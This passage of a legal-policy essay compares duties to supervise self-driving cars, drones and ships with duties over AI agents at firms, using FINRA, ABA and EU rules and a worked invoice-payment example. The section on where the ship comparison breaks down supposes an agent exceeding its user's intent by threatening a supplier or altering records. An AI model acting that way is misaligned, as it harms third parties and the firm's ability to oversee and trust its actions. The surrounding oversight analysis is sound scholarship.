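The Act relies on information to keep companies attentive. If a company gives false safety information or withholds it, the maximum sentence is 14 years when the omitted facts would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. An individual whom the company has nominated to answer for the information can also be guilty, unless they took all reasonable precautions. The nominee has to attend to whether the company is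 telling the regulator the truth, rather than to the road.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas since July 2021, but it still requires a natural person to be available as "technical supervisor". The supervisor can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres remotely.

The German law also frees the supervisor from constant watching by requiring that the vehicle be able to drive without it. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, it must put itself into a minimal-risk condition, usually by stopping safely. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor evaluates the proposal and decides whether to approve it.

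Under German law, the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre specified by its supervisor if it would endanger someone. It must instead stay in, or move to, a minimal-risk condition. Under the MASS Code, by contrast, operators should be able to override a ship's navigation system. The German rule makes sense for a car, which can usually stop where it is, but a ship that did not carry out its master's order and instead stopped in a traffic lane might cause the collision the master was trying to prevent.

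The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, and is liable for damage regardless of fault. In cars that still have a driver, a rule Germany adopted in 2017 allows the driver to turn away from traffic. The driver must remain alert enough to take over when the system asks, or when *obvious circumstances* show that it can no longer drive properly. For example, a driver who hears a tyre burst must react without waiting for an alert.

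### Notices for cars in California

Arizona could prosecute Rafaela Vasquez because she was in the driver's seat, but a police officer who stops an empty car has nobody to ticket. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) addressed this in rules finalised on 28 April 2026. When a driverless car commits a moving violation, police may now issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer, according to the trucking site CDLLife.

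The DMV then investigates. It can order the company to fix the problem, or restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to Particle News' *California lets police cite AV manufacturers for driverless car violations*. These measures may work better than a fine, which a large company could treat as a running cost. An illegal turn by one car may also reveal a fault in every car with the same software, and the DMV can limit them all. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists possible limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather.

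The rules also create duties of attention for people away from the car. Remote drivers and remote assistants need suitable qualifications and training. Nobody has to watch the whole journey, but companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Companies must also report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, which gives the DMV evidence of mistakes that no officer saw.

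### What is in force in December 2026

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention | In force since 14 July 2022 |
| German rules on vehicles without a driver | In force since July 2021 |
| UK vehicle authorisation, user-in-charge immunity and operator licensing | Enacted, but not in force |
| UK permits for automated passenger services | Available since 15 May 2026 |
| UK limits on calling a car "self-driving" in advertisements | Start on 7 January 2027 |
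| California's notices of noncompliance | Since 1 July 2026 |

Britain therefore has the most detailed scheme but has implemented little of it. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, and it plans to lay them before Parliament in 2027, according to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Much of the rest depends on regulations that ministers have yet to make, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains.

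The passenger permits allow driverless services sooner. The government issues them, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that they instead licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the car even while software drives it. The rides still had drivers at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). These drivers do the same job as Vasquez did, and they lack the immunity that the 2024 Act will give a user-in-charge.

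The UN regulation that the British government wanted to match passed in June 2026. It requires automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human and to record safety data. It was expected to take effect about a month later according to UN News (2026), but in early 2027 according to the British consultation.

### The pilot's duty to see and avoid

Aviation's look-out rule, section 91.113 of the US federal aviation regulations, requires each person operating an aircraft to stay vigilant and "see and avoid" other aircraft when weather permits, even if air traffic controllers are directing the flight. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear".

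This wording is harder to apply to software than Rule 5 of the collision regulations, which binds "every vessel". US aviation rules define "person" to include companies, so a corporate operator could owe the duty, but a company can see only through a person's eyes or a substitute for them. The rule also gives no figure for "well clear", a weakness it shares with "safe distance" at sea.

Pilots often fail to see other aircraft. In flight tests by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, pilots who had no warning of an approaching aircraft spotted it in a little over half of the encounters, typically from about a mile away. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see an object, recognise the danger, decide what to do and turn the aircraft. Two aircraft closing at 200 knots cover 0.7 nautical miles in that time, so a pilot who spots the other at one mile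 has about five seconds to spare.

### Measuring detect-and-avoid equipment

A large drone has no pilot on board to look out. Detect-and-avoid equipment replaces the pilot's eyes with radar, receivers for other aircraft's position broadcasts, and software that predicts conflicts. To test it, engineers had to put figures on "well clear". The US industry standard DO-365, for larger drones, does this with three conditions. Away from airports, a drone is no longer well clear if the two aircraft are within 450 feet of each other vertically, are on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and have 35 seconds or less on a measure of time called modified tau. For two aircraft flying straight at each other, this is

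$$\tau = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{rs}$$

where *r* is the horizontal distance between them, *s* is the speed at which they are closing and *D* is 4,000 feet. Subtracting *D*² makes the warning come earlier, so that an aircraft that approaches slowly does not get too close before the time runs down. At a closing speed of 200 knots (338 feet per second), τ reaches 35 seconds when *r* is about 13,000 feet, or 2.1 nautical miles. The equipment has to act before then, at more than twice the distance from which the pilots in the tests typically spotted another aircraft.

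Engineers then simulate many encounters and calculate a risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the equipment divided by the probability without it. In an invented example, 1,000 encounters produce 100 near-collisions when neither aircraft reacts and 20 when the drone uses its equipment, so the ratio is 0.2. A pilot who spots the other aircraft slightly more than half the time, and then always avoids it, would have a ratio slightly under 0.5. On this rough comparison the equipment is much better, though the result depends on how realistic the simulated encounters are.

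Shipping has nothing this precise for Rule 5. A numerical "safe distance" would let designers test collision-avoidance software in the same way, but it would have to differ between harbours and the open sea, just as the drone standard uses smaller distances near airports.

Meeting a technical standard does not change section 91.113. The FAA has usually dealt with the difference between the two by authorising particular drone operations with conditions, such as requiring observers on the ground or an aircraft to follow the drone.

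### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 of the FAA's regulations, adopted in 2016, requires the remote pilot of a small drone to be able to see it throughout the flight, with vision "unaided by any device other than corrective lenses". Even on a functional reading, a camera could not satisfy those words. COLREG has no similar wording, though there was less reason to include it in 1972. An operator who wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight under Part 107 needs a waiver, and has to show that the flight will be safe even though the pilot cannot see the drone.

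In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general set of rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The final rule could differ, so the proposal is a better guide to the FAA's approach than to operators' obligations. Under the proposal, a company would hold a permit or certificate and appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for safety. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones and step in when needed, but would not need a pilot's licence. Data services would help operators plan routes that do not conflict, and manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted standards.

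The most contentious part set out when drones would have to give way to other aircraft. They would have to give way to any aircraft that broadcast its position, and in busy airspace or over crowded areas they would also have to detect and avoid those that did not. Elsewhere, a drone would generally have the right of way over an aircraft that was not broadcasting, so the pilot of an old light aircraft without a transmitter would have to see a small drone and keep clear of it. This would move part of the duty to watch from the drone to the pilots who were there first, and people are bad at spotting small drones from the air. The alternative, putting radar or other sensors on every delivery drone, would add considerable cost and weight. The MASS Code, by contrast, gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

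### Who does each job

| Scheme | Noticing | Judging | Stepping in | Answering for the result | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, article 34 bis | Driving system | Driving system | Driving system | Whoever national law names | The driver's other duties |
| UK, with a user-in-charge | Software; the person notices transition demands | Software | Software, then the person after a handover | Self-driving entity; the person for their own condition and driving | Danger that only the person notices |
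| UK, nobody in charge | Software; the operator detects problems | Software | Software; the operator responds to problems | Self-driving entity and operator | How closely the operator's staff must watch |
| Germany, no driver | Software; the supervisor receives its signals | Software; the supervisor assesses proposed manoeuvres | Software; the supervisor can switch it off | Keeper; the supervisor for personal fault | Danger that the vehicle does not signal |
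| California, no driver | Software | Software | Software; remote staff can help | Manufacturer, through its permit | Breaches that neither police nor data reveal |
| Crewed aircraft in the US | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot in command | Aircraft too hard to see in time |
| US drones within sight | Remote pilot, sometimes with an observer | Remote pilot | Remote pilot | Remote pilot in command | Flights that go out of sight |
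| US drones out of sight, 2025 proposal | Drone and data services | Software | Software; a flight coordinator if necessary | Operating company and its supervisor | Aircraft that neither broadcast nor spot the drone |

The British gap is the most uncomfortable. Suppose a user-in-charge looks up from the newspaper and sees a child, whom the car has not detected, about to run into the road. The user could brake, but commits no driving offence by doing nothing. Germany's rule for cars with a driver would require the user to take over if the system's failure was obvious. The British rule seems callous in this case, but a duty to intervene would be hard to limit to such cases. Prosecutors would ask after every crash whether the user should have looked up sooner, and users would have to watch the road again to protect themselves. Parliament could have imposed a narrower duty to act only on danger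 the user has seen, though this would give users a reason not to look.

Germany's technical supervisor has a similar problem. The supervisor can respond when a vehicle stops and sends a request for help, but has no duty to notice when a vehicle is making an error that its own system hasn't detected. Both schemes rely mainly on approval before the vehicle goes on the road, and on companies' monitoring afterwards, to deal with such errors. This is reasonable if approval is strict, because a person who has been told not to watch is unlikely to notice a rare error.

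## Applying supervision duties to AI agents that act alone

Britain and Germany require an authority to approve a vehicle before it can drive itself on public roads. An AI agent in an office usually starts work once a firm gives it a password, without an authority having tested it, so the law that applies is mostly older duties to supervise staff and check their work. Four such duties now matter for agents: a broker's duty to supervise, an American lawyer's duty over nonlawyer assistance, human oversight under the EU's AI Act, and human intervention under EU data protection law.

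### A broker's duty to supervise and review

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the private body that regulates brokerages in the United States, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its main supervision rule, *3110. Supervision*, requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law. The system must cover the activities of each "associated person", a term that FINRA's by-laws essentially limit to people, so a firm does not supervise an AI agent as an associated person.

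But the rule also requires procedures for a registered principal, a manager qualified to supervise, to review "all transactions" of the firm's securities business and record the review in writing. This duty applies regardless of who or what placed the order, so it covers the trades that the brokerage's agent made overnight. The rule does not require review before a trade, so a supervisor who reads the night's orders at eight may comply and still be too late to help the client.

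The phrase "all transactions" also does not require a firm to examine each transaction in detail if it has a reasonably designed system for picking out the riskiest ones. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014) states that when software picks them, a principal must review the software's parameters and document that review. The principal remains responsible for the supervision and for any deficiency in the criteria that makes the system unreasonable.

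The notice goes further for emails and other messages. A firm can show that it reviewed a message that its screening software did not select for a closer look, provided the software keeps an electronic record of having checked it. Software can therefore do most of the reading. But a person who merely opens a message has not reviewed it under the rule. Years before AI agents arrived, FINRA had in effect accepted a functional reading of "review", but only for noticing which messages need a closer look. People must still judge whether the screening criteria are good enough and answer for the result.

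### FINRA's guidance on agents

FINRA has not changed the supervision rule for AI. In June 2024, its *Regulatory Notice 24-09* reminded firms that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral and still apply when firms use generative AI. In December 2025, *GenAI*, part of FINRA's annual oversight report, warned that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, and reason in so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track and restrict an agent's actions and where to put a "human in the loop", but it did not require a human at any particular point.

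A month later Ruppert, who runs FINRA's regulatory operations, described in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* what firms had told FINRA's staff about their agents. The examples included agents that execute trades and agents that monitor trading for manipulation, so at some firms one agent may soon be checking another's trades. Ruppert warns that agents lack tacit knowledge and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision assumes, but says the post creates no new requirements or interpretations.

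Law firms have read this material differently. DLA Piper (2025) concluded that FINRA expects at least some human oversight "and/or modified quality control testing", so testing could replace some of the human oversight. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* argues that a firm's obligations "shift materially" once a system can take action instead of only generating content. Given Ruppert's disclaimer, the obligation itself has probably not shifted, but a system that can place orders can do more damage than one that drafts emails, so a reasonable firm has to do more to control it.

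FINRA's newest report is more specific. It was published on 7 December 2026, by which time a quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). Among other practices, FINRA suggests that firms keep detailed activity logs, establish clear authority to shut an agent down, and give agents no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. The brokerage's agent places orders all night, so it has trading access that FINRA suggests firms should not allow. The practices are suggestions, but an examiner who finds such an agent will probably ask what the firm did instead.

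### A lawyer's duty over nonlawyer assistance

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers in states that adopt them. Under Model Rule 5.3, a lawyer who supervises a nonlawyer, such as a paralegal, must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's obligations. The firm's managing lawyers must have measures that give reasonable assurance of this. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance", which makes it easier to apply to services and software, although the text still refers to a "person".

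A lawyer is also responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if the lawyer learns of it in time to prevent or reduce the harm and fails to act. This part of the rule does little about an agent that files court documents at night, because the lawyer doesn't find out until morning. On its own, it would even give lawyers a reason not to check on the agent. The duty to put measures in place beforehand largely addresses both problems.

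The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* notes that the opinion covers supervision and builds on Rule 5.3. According to Vaquill's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, lawyers may breach their duty of competence if they use a tool's output without independently checking it as thoroughly as the task requires.

The opinion deals with tools whose output a lawyer then uses, but an agent that files on its own leaves the lawyer no chance to check that output first. Software could do some of the checking by confirming against a database that every case cited in a brief exists, which would catch the best-known kind of mistake. It's much harder to confirm automatically that a case supports the argument. In US federal courts, a lawyer must also sign each filing and certify that it rests on a reasonable inquiry, so someone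 has to review court papers before the agent files them.

### Oversight and intervention in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware that they may trust it too much, override it, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

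Article 14 requires the overseer to be a natural person, so software can't fill the role. But it does not require anyone to watch continuously, and it scales the oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context. Most of article 14 is about the overseer's capability, so Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* is a little unfair to it in arguing that laws of this kind require a human to be present without ensuring that the human is capable of overseeing. Htin is right, though, that telling people about over-reliance does not stop it.

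These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU amended the Act to delay them. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the core chapter on high-risk systems, which contains articles 14 and 26, now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as screening job applicants. It applies to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

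The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether article 14 will cover an agent depends on what it is for. The article will cover an agent that rejects job applicants, but generally not one that pays a company's bills, however much money it handles.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

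This duty requires a human to respond when asked, but doesn't require anyone to watch the agent. If a bank's agent wrongly refuses a loan overnight, nobody at the bank has to notice. The applicant has to notice, and can then ask for a human. This works tolerably for a refused loan, because the applicant knows about the refusal, but badly for harm that the person never discovers.

A company can also avoid article 22 by involving a person in the decision, but European data protection authorities have advised that this must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Having a clerk approve whatever the agent recommends therefore does not take the decision outside the article.

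### Two thousand invoices overnight

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts department uses an agent that matches supplier invoices to orders and pays 2,000 of them overnight. Under the firm's written policy, which is older than the agent, a manager "reviews" payments. The policy is not a law, but it can acquire legal weight. A listed American company has to assess its financial controls every year, and after a loss an insurer or a court may ask whether the firm followed its own procedures.

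At two minutes each, reading every invoice takes about 67 hours. A manager with an eight-hour shift can read 240. If five of the 2,000 payments are faulty and the manager picks 240 at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{1995}{240}}{\binom{2000}{240}} \approx 1 - 0.88^5 \approx 47\%$$

The fraction is the probability that all 240 come from the 1,995 good payments.

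| Invoices read | Time | Chance of finding at least one of five faults |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 hour | 7% |
| 240 | 8 hours | 47% |
| 901 | 30 hours | 95% |
| 2,000 | 67 hours | 100% |

These figures assume that the manager recognises every fault. If the manager misses four in ten, roughly as Yan's participants did when they approved actions one at a time, the 47% falls to 31%. Sampling is much better at revealing widespread faults than at catching rare ones. If the agent had misread something common and made 50 faulty payments, a manager who recognised every fault would almost certainly find at least one in a sample of 240.

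The manager also reads the sample in the morning, after the agent has sent the payments. Whatever "reviews" means, the firm would do better to let the agent prepare payments overnight and send them at five the next afternoon. Few invoices are too urgent to wait nine hours.

### A functional reading of "reviews"

On a functional reading, the firm complies if some process finds faulty payments as well as the manager would. The approach in FINRA's 2014 notice fits this reading. The manager approves the criteria, software checks all 2,000 payments and holds the suspicious ones, and the manager reviews those.

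Suppose the criteria hold 120 payments because the supplier is new, the bank details have changed or the amount is unusually large. The manager takes four hours to read those and spends the other four on 120 payments chosen at random from the remaining 1,880. If the criteria have a 60% chance of catching each faulty payment, and the faults are independent, the manager will see at least one of the five more than 99% of the time. But faults with the same cause may look alike, so the criteria may catch either all five or none. If they have a 60% chance of catching all five, the manager's chance of seeing at least one is about 71%.

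The firm would need evidence that the substitute reviews payments. It should put the review criteria in writing and record who approved them and why. The log should show a check of every payment, including those that passed. The firm should also plant false invoices and count how many the process finds. This test matters most if the checker is a language model, because a manager can predict very little about what the model will hold from an instruction to hold anything unusual. The checker should not be a second copy of the paying agent. FINRA's rule requires firms to stop supervisors from supervising their own activities, and a copy is likely to misread an invoice the same way the original did and approve the payment.

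There also needs to be some proof that the manager did the reading. Htin recommends "friction", meaning that reviewers do part of the task before they see the machine's answer. The manager could look up a supplier's bank details in the contract, type them in, and only then see where the agent proposes to send the money.

### Evidence of equivalent review

Equivalence requires more, because the firm has to prove to someone that the software performs as well as the manager. A firm has no flag State to decide this, so the finance director would probably approve the substitute, and the external auditor might test it.

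The comparison is far easier to make than for a ship. The firm can test both the manager and the software on 200 planted faults. If the manager finds 120 and the software 180, the difference is too large to be explained by chance. The firm can also rerun old invoices, though it knows the right answer only for mistakes that somebody found at the time. And it can measure the agent's error rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one payment in 2,000 is faulty, someone would have to check about 6,000 consecutive payments and find no fault. That would take three nights of payments and 200 hours of reading, compared with 34 ship-years for the illustrative ship test.

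However, the result goes out of date sooner than it would for a ship, because fraudsters will send more of whatever an agent accepts, whereas weather does not respond to a ship's software. The firm would have to keep planting new kinds of fault and repeat the comparison when the developer changes the model. It should also count the money lost, because a process that finds more small errors but misses a million-dollar payment is not equivalent to a manager who would have stopped it.

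### Supervision from a distance

An AI agent that makes payments is difficult to supervise because it works while its manager is asleep. Distance hardly matters, since the manager was never physically present when payments were made, whereas supervising a ship remotely means moving a person off the bridge.

A manager on call, perhaps in another time zone, could watch the agent's log and stop it. Suppose the manager needs five minutes to answer an alarm, log in and press stop. If the agent spreads its 2,000 payments over eight hours, it sends one every 14 seconds, and about 21 more will go out before the manager stops it. If it sends ten a second, it will finish in under three and a half minutes, before the manager can stop it. The firm could slow the agent down by releasing the payments in 20 batches of 100, about 25 minutes apart, so that a prompt response limits the damage to one batch.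 These measures work only if something raises the alarm, and an agent that misreads an invoice will not report the error.

Drills would provide evidence of whether the person on call can stop the agent in time. The firm should trigger false alarms at different hours and measure how long the person takes to stop the agent and how much money moves in that time. It should also confirm that the stop mechanism works when the agent is malfunctioning, and that the person on call isn't watching several other agents that could need attention at once.

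FINRA's move towards remote supervision is a useful precedent for gathering evidence before changing a rule. Under its supervision rule, FINRA still expects a principal to be physically present in each supervisory office regularly, but it ran a pilot in which firms inspected their offices remotely. *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages* (Shaw, 2026) reports that after nearly two years FINRA was satisfied enough to propose a permanent rule. FINRA said that data from the pilot informed the proposal. The pilot does not show that anyone can supervise an agent in real time, because a remote inspector examines people and records that will still be available later.

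### Giving the duty to the firm or the developer

The policy on payments makes one manager responsible for something nobody can do. As Htin points out, when a rule requires oversight that people cannot reliably perform, they breach it merely by operating the system. Giving the duty to an organisation avoids this, because an organisation can hire more reviewers, buy better software or send fewer payments. FINRA's rule already places final responsibility for supervision on the firm, although individual principals remain responsible for their part.

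Artzt and deVadoss would apply the duties to the decision to delegate. An organisation that lets an agent act without prior human review should define the agent's authority in advance. If several parties are involved, they should agree explicitly on who is responsible for what. The manufacturer's evidence would be a record of who gave the agent access to the bank account, what limits they set, and why.

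The developer is a less obvious candidate. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that draws on British law for automated vehicles, proposes five levels of autonomy for agents. Responsibility would stay largely with the user at the lowest levels and move towards developers as users lose control. However, the deployer often chooses the level. A firm can require a person to approve every payment an agent makes, then drop that requirement without the developer knowing.

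*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on the law of agency, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that an AI system cannot be a legal agent, partly because it cannot hold property or forfeit a licence. That leaves the company that provides the service as the only plausible legal agent, with full responsibility for what the software does. The paper also notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap what they owe.

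The most sensible way to divide the duty is by what each party can see. The manufacturer knows its suppliers and can notice that one has changed banks. The developer can see the model's behaviour across many customers and knows when a new version goes out. Htin proposes something close to this. Deployers would have to design a job that a person can actually do and train staff on how the system fails, developers would have to show that the system is robust, and both would have to monitor and report failures. As evidence, the developer would provide test results on tasks like the customer's, notice of each update, and a list of failures that other customers have reported, so that firms don't each have to discover the same fault separately.

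### Where the comparison with ships works

The payment agent can have an operational envelope much like the cargo ship's. The firm might allow it to pay up to $5,000 per invoice, only to approved suppliers, and only to bank details that have not changed. These limits are better than the ship's in one respect. Nobody can stop fog from closing in on the ship, but the bank can enforce some of the agent's limits from outside. For example, it can refuse a payment over $5,000 no matter what the agent has misunderstood.

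Handover also works better, because a manager who receives an invoice outside the limits may have until its due date to decide. As at sea, the person must be able to use the control they receive. Interface says explicitly that an override or approval prompt can shift responsibility back to users only if they are able to intervene.

The safest fallback for a payment agent is usually to send nothing. A late payment may lead to a fee and some lost goodwill, but this is less serious than a ship stopping in a traffic lane. Stopping can do more harm in some other office tasks. If the brokerage's agent has bought shares for a client and stops before placing the sale meant to pay for them, the client is left exposed. The firm therefore has to choose a fallback for each stage of a task, as the MASS Code does for each part of a voyage.

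The comparison also holds for the people an agent deals with. An officer on another ship relies on the cargo ship to turn when ships normally turn. Similarly, a supplier who receives an agent's message confirming a price will rely on it to buy materials. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that a major purpose of agency law, often overlooked, is to protect such third parties. So an agent's dealings with outsiders should follow ordinary business practice, even if it does its internal work in a way no clerk would.

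### Where it breaks down

A ship that meets another can turn, change speed or signal, and 41 rules cover the choice. An AI agent is given a goal and chooses how to reach it. If the manufacturer tells its agent to clear up a dispute with a supplier, the agent might pay the invoice, promise a discount, threaten to cancel the contract or alter the record. A limit on payments would not prevent it from promising a discount. The agent also has no instrument for checking whether an action is within what its user meant, as a ship has for measuring wind speed. The manufacturer can narrow the task by removing the agent's access to email and records, but this makes the agent much less useful.

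A fault in shared software might affect a fleet of ten ships, but thousands of firms may use the same AI model, and a developer can update it for all of them in one night. Replacing people with copies of one model can also make a mistake more widespread within a single firm. If ten clerks divide 2,000 invoices and one misreads a new tax rule, about 200 payments are at risk, but if an agent handles all the invoices and misreads the rule, all 2,000 are at risk. FINRA suggests that firms record which model version they used and when, which would at least let them find the affected payments afterwards.

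AI agents can also leave a person less time to intervene. In the crossing described earlier, the operator had 14 minutes before the bulk carrier arrived. The payment agent completes an action every 14 seconds, and trading software can be far faster. At such speeds, a person can set limits beforehand and fix problems afterwards, but most interventions in between have to be automatic.

Nobody certifies the agent the way a flag State certifies a ship. FINRA qualifies the principals and examines the firms, but it doesn't license their software. The AI Act will require an assessment of high-risk systems before they go on the market, though the developer will usually do it, and the invoice agent is not high-risk. The evidence about planted faults and stopping times therefore stays inside the firm unless an auditor or a court asks for it.

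It is also unclear what human error rate the agent must match. Shipping has casualty records, however incomplete, but there is no accepted figure for how often a careful clerk pays a false invoice or a competent broker misunderstands a client. A firm can measure its own clerks' errors before replacing them, as the manufacturer could. But it may not be able to count errors in advice at all, because two good brokers might disagree about the right answer.

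### The argument that existing standards suffice

Many regulators and lawyers would say that none of this calls for new duties. A standard such as "reasonably designed" already requires more supervision of a riskier system, whether it consists of trainees or software. FINRA takes this position in its guidance, and its treatment of automated review in 2014 shows that the standard can cover a new technology without an amendment.

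In a 1947 negligence case, a US appeals court had to decide whether a barge owner was partly at fault because the attendant was ashore when the barge broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. He found it fair to require an attendant on board during working hours. The formula is a test of whether a watcher was worth having, so it can be applied to the manufacturer as easily as to the barge owner.

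Suppose a reviewer costs $45 an hour and five payments of $400 go wrong on a typical night. Reading every invoice costs $3,000 and saves at most $2,000, so negligence law would not require it. Reading only the 120 payments that the software holds costs $180. If that catches three of the five errors, it saves $1,200, and a firm that skipped this review would be negligent. Htin also prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because negligence can impose a continuing duty to monitor a model that changes. Under strict liability, a developer would pay whether or not it had taken care.

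The weakness of this argument is that it depends on numbers that can be hard to know. If the average faulty payment is $50,000, reading all 2,000 invoices is clearly worth the expense, and the duty changes completely. Courts can estimate *P* for a barge in a busy harbour, but nobody knows it for a new agent, so a firm may learn what was reasonable only when it loses a lawsuit. Firms don't seem to be working this out themselves. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reported in August that few had adopted clear policies on human oversight. Danish Standards explains that European lawmakers, who had the same worry about their own Act, postponed its high-risk rules partly so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines first.

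Some existing duties are not flexible. FINRA's rule on communications with the public requires a qualified principal to approve most retail communications before use. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based* reports FINRA's view that this approval is hard to carry out for large volumes of AI-generated content. In July 2026, FINRA asked for comments in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* on changing the rule, rather than reinterpreting "approve" to include software. Under the proposal, each firm would decide, based on risk, which communications a person must approve in advance. The requirements for "natural persons" in article 14 and human intervention in article 22 are just as fixed, and letting software fill those roles would require legislation.

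The case for leaving the text alone is convincing for a duty such as the broker's general duty to supervise. Firms lack agreed tests, such as how many planted faults a reviewing system should find, and FINRA could publish those as guidance. The manufacturer needs even less, because it can rewrite its own policy so that software checks all 2,000 payments, the manager reads the ones the software holds, and no payment goes out before 5 p.m.

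## Who is responsible when no one was watching

A firm can change its own policy on who reviews payments, but courts decide who bears the loss when its AI agent harms an outsider. They usually do so by examining what people did. In a negligence case, a judge asks what a reasonably attentive person would have noticed. In some other cases, such as disputes over mistaken contracts, the judge asks what someone actually knew. Both questions are awkward to answer when software acted alone, because nobody was watching or knew what it was doing.

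Suppose a California company manages an apartment building with a ground-floor bookshop, and an AI agent handles tenants' messages overnight. At 11 p.m. a tenant sends a long complaint about parking and mentions in the last line that water is spreading across the kitchen floor. The agent files the message under parking. At 3 a.m. the bookshop's ceiling collapses and ruins $40,000 of stock. An attentive clerk would have read the last line and called a plumber. The bookshop's owner wants compensation for the loss.

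### Fault in collisions at sea

Under the 1910 Collision Convention, which many countries apply but the United States never joined, a ship whose fault causes a collision pays for the damage. If both are at fault, each is liable in proportion to its fault. If the collision was an accident, or its cause remains in doubt, each bears its own loss. The Convention attributes fault to "vessels" but does not define fault. In 1910, a vessel's fault was always the fault of people, either those navigating it or those who had sent it out badly equipped.

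Suppose the cargo ship with the empty bridge fails to give way to a ferry, and the ferry's officer reacts a little late. The cargo ship suffers $1 million of damage and the ferry $4 million.

| The court's finding | Cargo ship's owner bears | Ferry's owner bears |
|---|---|---|
| Both at fault, the cargo ship 70% and the ferry 30% | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |
| The software's mistake is not fault, so only the ferry is at fault | Nothing | $5 million |
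| Neither at fault | $1 million | $4 million |

If a software mistake could not count as fault, the ferry's owner would pay for the whole accident because its officer was slightly slow. No court is likely to accept that result, but a judge who wants to avoid it has to identify a fault on the cargo ship's side. The easiest place to look is the manoeuvre, because the collision regulations bind the vessel and a court can check the ship's track against them without knowing who or what steered it. The ferry's owner could also blame the master ashore for not intervening, though if the link was down, that would be the misplaced blame Elish warned about. Or it could blame the cargo ship's owner for using inadequate software.

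The ferry's owner can also argue from article 5 of the Convention, which makes a ship liable for a pilot's fault even where the law required it to take the pilot. If a shipowner must pay for the mistakes of a pilot it could not refuse, it should surely pay for the mistakes of software it chose. But a pilot is a person, whom a court can call careless in the ordinary sense.

Article 6 helps the cargo ship's owner because it abolishes legal presumptions of fault in collision cases. One such presumption is the American rule that a ship in breach of the regulations must prove the breach did not contribute to the collision. In a country that applies the Convention, the ferry's owner would have to prove that the empty bridge contributed to the collision, even if a court read "sight and hearing" literally.

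An owner's knowledge can affect how much it pays. Under the 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, an owner can cap its liability at an amount based on the ship's size. It loses the cap only if it personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that such a loss would probably result. Owners rarely lose the cap even on crewed ships, and it would be especially hard to take it away from an owner whose managers never look at how the software performs. The rule therefore gives owners little reason to find out about near misses.

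### The passage plan of the *CMA CGM Libra*

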